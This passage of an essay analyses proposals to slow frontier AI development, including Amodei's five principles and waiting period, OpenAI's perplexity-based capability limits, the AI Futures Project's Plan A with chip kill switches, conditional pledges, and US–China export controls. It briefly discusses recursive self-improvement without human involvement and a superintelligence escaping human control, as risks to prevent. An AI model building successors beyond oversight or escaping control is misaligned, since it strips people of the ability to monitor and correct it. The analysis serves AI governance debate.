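3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

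The second step is the easiest for a leading company to accept, since its American rivals slow down with it. But it may be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws before giving the public more confidence in their safety work.

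In November Amodei proposed to make much of this compulsory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They also disclose serious incidents.
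- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency, or an outside body that it authorizes, tests the models and audits the companies. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. The agency can extend the wait.
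- **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials can stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

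A leading company would care a great deal about which models the wait covers, because that affects whether it would keep its lead. Suppose company A finishes a model 60 days before company B finishes an equally good one. If both must wait 90 days, A can start using its model for research on day 90 and B on day 150, so A is still 60 days ahead. But if the law covered only models that beat every existing one, B would not have to wait and could start on day 60, a month before A. Mynavi describes the rule as covering frontier models with greatly improved capabilities, which could mean improved over the company's own last model or over the best in the world.

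The wait would also use up some of the American lead over China, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each new generation of models were delayed by a full 90 days in the United States and Chinese companies did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. A 12-month lead with 60-day waits would last six generations. The actual loss would be smaller, because American companies could keep working with their older models and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Still, the United States could not keep repeating the wait and stay ahead unless China joined or something else slowed China down.

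Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that the rules would let established companies write the terms and shut out newcomers. Since the principles apply only at or near the frontier, they would spare most small companies. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would need enough money to cover audits, evaluators and delays, which would help the companies already there.

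### Limits that apply at a threshold

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not specify the safety milestone developers must reach before crossing the limits, or who would verify it.

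Altman and Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Society could relax these limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman said the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models. They also said they wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

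A threshold affects a lead differently from a waiting period, because the leader reaches it first and has to stop while the others keep advancing. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and good enough safeguards take seven months to develop. If the leader publishes its methods and the rival can use them at once, both can cross the threshold seven months after the leader reached it, and the lead is gone. If the rival has to develop its own safeguards from scratch after reaching the threshold, it crosses at thirteen months, still six months behind the leader.

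A company that wants to stay ahead has a reason to keep its safety methods secret, but the race to the top requires companies to share them. Altman and Brockman call for shared safety standards, but a standard only specifies what a company must show. An agreement could remove the incentive for secrecy by requiring companies to share their methods too, though the leader would then give up its lead.

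The limit on superintelligence itself does more to weaken the race. If nobody is allowed to build a system far beyond human understanding, the winner is less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and coming second is less frightening. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. But the limit only has this effect if everyone expects it to hold. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, may also be a poor guide to danger, since predicting text well is not the same as being able to attack a computer network.

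Altman and Brockman also want developers to keep competing "commercially and nationally". They don't say what would happen to a developer or country that refused the limits. Altman had reportedly told employees in September that OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories, but admitted that some could refuse. StartupCafe's *OpenAI ia în calcul încetinirea dezvoltării inteligenţei artificiale* attributes this to anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg.

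### A deal that lets others catch up

In July 2026, six authors at the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, a deal between the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. Unlike Amodei, the authors don't try to preserve anyone's lead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Each country could take the time it needed without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

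80,000 Hours lists four principles behind the plan. The governments would ban rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research. Frontier training centers would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, though data centers that serve customers would stay private. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability. Finally, the two countries would keep the deal reversible, for example by giving each kill switches for computing power the other had added since the agreement.

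The kill switches address the problem of trust. A country that broke the deal could not use its new chips to race ahead, because its rival could destroy them. The United States also wouldn't have to give up its original advantage immediately. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, which gave it a lead of one or two years. America would keep most of that advantage if the deal collapsed early and both countries lost only their new chips.

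A lead in chips would not last the whole ten years, because chips wear out and become obsolete, and before long most of the useful ones on both sides would be new. Nobody can take back published research, so a country that was ahead because of its methods would lose that part of its lead permanently, even if the deal failed after a year. Someone who wants a particular country to win would therefore find the transparency harder to accept than the delay.

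Plan A appeals to a country that is behind because it spreads power. The country doesn't have to accept second place, and it gets to see how the leader trains its models. A leader might still agree if it feared disaster more than a rival's success, as in the first row of the table of bargains.

The AI Futures Project says that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace development. One reader replied that no law allows this. But the government did find ways to hold models back in 2026. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted access to finished models, but an order to slow down training might well need new legislation.

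The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Who slows | What happens to leads | Who checks | What happens if someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody yet | No change | Nobody yet; the signatories want governments to develop the tools | No provision |
| Amodei's five principles | American companies at or near the frontier | Companies keep their order if all wait equally, but their lead over China may shrink | An agency, auditors and embedded evaluators | Officials can block training, use or release |
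| Amodei's global coordination | Democracies and China | Democracies stay ahead, with help from export controls | Governments, by methods still to be agreed | Export controls continue |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Any developer that reaches one | The leader may lose ground while it waits | No named inspector | No provision |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Other companies and countries catch up | Both governments, helped by published research | The rival can destroy chips added since the deal |

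### Pledges that bind only if everyone joins

A would-be leader can avoid the risk of slowing down alone by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, takes this approach. It says several well-funded laboratories, in more than one country, would have to agree before a slowdown meant much, a condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. StartupCafe reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they can't slow down alone because less careful competitors would take over, although each has now slowed down alone for a few weeks.

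A promise of this kind can be useful even to players who would otherwise race. In Grace's arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −1. Suppose they can sign an enforceable pledge not to build that takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, each gets 0, and if either refuses, both get −1 as before. Signing can't make either player worse off, and a player who wants to be ahead has no reason to fear being the only one who stops.

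Such a pledge works much less well with many players. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 80 percent likely to join, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. If the pledge took effect once four of the five had joined, the chance would rise to 74 percent. But the company left out could continue at full speed while the rest slowed down, so each would have a reason to let the others sign first. Requiring everyone to join removes that reason, but it also lets any one company block the agreement.

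The critic Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional pledge one that never has to be kept. Outsiders also learn very little from such a pledge, because until every rival has joined, a company that means its promise behaves exactly like one that doesn't. And a company can easily make the condition impossible to meet by defining "rivals" to include every new company and every developer of open-weight models.

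A company can make its pledge to slow down more believable by naming the rivals that have to join, the measure of progress, the inspector and the start date. It can also give something up before the slowdown begins. OpenAI said it published its perplexity results, despite their commercial sensitivity, to help establish a shared measure of progress. That is a small sacrifice compared with giving up six months of training, but a company that never meant to accept a limit would have had less reason to make it.

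A pledge could also require larger slowdowns as more companies joined. A leader might slow down slightly if its two closest rivals did, and much more if China did too. This would suit a company that wants to stay ahead, because how much it slowed down would depend on who was still racing. A company a year behind could refuse to join without doing the others much harm, provided they stopped for much less than a year.

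### Asking China to slow down while holding it back

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China and to keep restricting what China can buy. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and that he wanted action against chip smuggling. In November Amodei supported three bills on chip exports, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

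Amodei wants to do both because he fears a Chinese lead, which he says would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). If democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead, a longer lead lets them slow down for longer. Controls also protect them if talks fail or China cheats. Mowshowitz accepts this part of the argument. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

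Chinese state media saw the combination as the real purpose of the essay. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reported that the Global Times editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese development first, so that the gap would grow, and only then negotiate a slowdown. The editorial named the chip restrictions, the campaign against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and tighter security against model theft. China's Foreign Ministry separately dismissed his warning as fearmongering.

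The newspaper called this a hidden agenda, which is unfair because Amodei had published it. Its description of the order of events is more accurate. Aschenbrenner openly proposed much the same order, as did Amodei in 2024. The editorial also argues that excluding Chinese companies would raise the cost of trial and error and the risk of losing control of AI. A Chinese developer that can't see how others solved a problem may have to repeat their mistakes. But that is a much stronger reason to share safety research than to sell China more chips.

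The example at the start of the section shows when the controls would prevent a deal. Suppose they raise the American chance of leading from 70 to 80 percent, and the United States tightens them only as part of the deal. China would still gain from the deal if it thought an American lead half as good as its own, but it would refuse if it thought an American lead as bad as catastrophe. If the controls apply whether or not China signs, it does better by signing whichever view it holds, because signing at least makes the world safer. But then the United States can't use the controls to win China's agreement unless it is willing to relax them, and Amodei wants to keep them in place.

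It is also easier to get countries to sign an agreement than to comply with it. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that a country that expects to lose the race anyway has less to lose by taking risks. China can hardly tell whether an American slowdown is meant for safety or meant to last only until America's lead has grown. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial tone leads to good outcomes.

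Some measures would serve both the aim of keeping a lead and the aim of slowing AI down. A government that knows where advanced chips are can enforce export controls, and inspectors would need much the same information to verify a slowdown. An incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei welcomed in November, gives neither side a lead. The Toda Peace Institute suggests that the United Nations General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, drawing on arms control between rivals that didn't trust each other. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would help set the standards for testing.

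For now, the American government is unwilling to negotiate a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea because he wants to keep the lead over China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concludes from his refusal and China's that a negotiated slowdown probably won't happen, although he thinks China is so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. The refusals also reinforce each other, because Trump can cite China's progress as a reason to hurry, and Beijing can cite his wish to win as a reason to distrust any American proposal.

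Congress may be more willing than the president to slow AI down. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely. A law based on the five principles would slow American companies whether or not China agreed to do the same.

### Why some people want no winner at all

People who want a halt object to any agreement that keeps someone in a position to win. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* includes a draft treaty that would forbid building superintelligence until people can do it safely. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. It recommends the treaty anyway, on the grounds that racing would be more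 dangerous.

This makes sense if whoever builds superintelligence is likely to lose control of it. In the formula at the start of the section, suppose a is 90 percent in a race and 10 percent after a long halt, and v is 0.5. A race that the United States is certain to win is then worth 0.1, while a halt after which China is certain to lead is worth 0.45. Someone who believes these numbers should gladly give up the lead, and would see arguing over who keeps it as a distraction.

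An agreement that preserves a lead also leaves the leader close to the most dangerous stage. If developers pause three months short of superintelligence, anyone who breaks the agreement can get there in three months, perhaps before the others notice. Stopping several years short gives inspectors many more chances to catch a cheater. Supporters of a halt prefer to stop early for this reason, while people who want to use a lead to pause at the last moment prefer to stop late because research is more useful then.

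Nate Soares of MIRI applied the same standard to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it decent by the standards of 2024 but said it understated the danger. He argued that officials would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help against self-improving machines. Mowshowitz thought some of this was too harsh, and argued that the letter's vague wording was right because it allowed more people to sign.

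Max Tegmark doesn't expect AI companies to stop on their own. He told CBS News that their leaders feel an irresistible pressure not to be overtaken, and that he wants the race to superintelligence to become so disreputable that the US government steps in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures on a Future of Life Institute statement against building superintelligence. If a ban applied to every company, none would have to judge whether it could risk stopping first.

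A halt would delay medical and scientific advances along with the danger, which is one of Amodei's objections to it. It would also make cheating more valuable, because a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain little while others were making steady progress but could get far ahead if they had stopped. So a halt would need even stricter inspection than pacing, and governments don't yet have the tools for either. Micah Carroll of OpenAI gave this lack of tools as a reason for signing the July letter. He thought the world might urgently need an international slowdown or an indefinite ban, and should build the means to carry one out before then.
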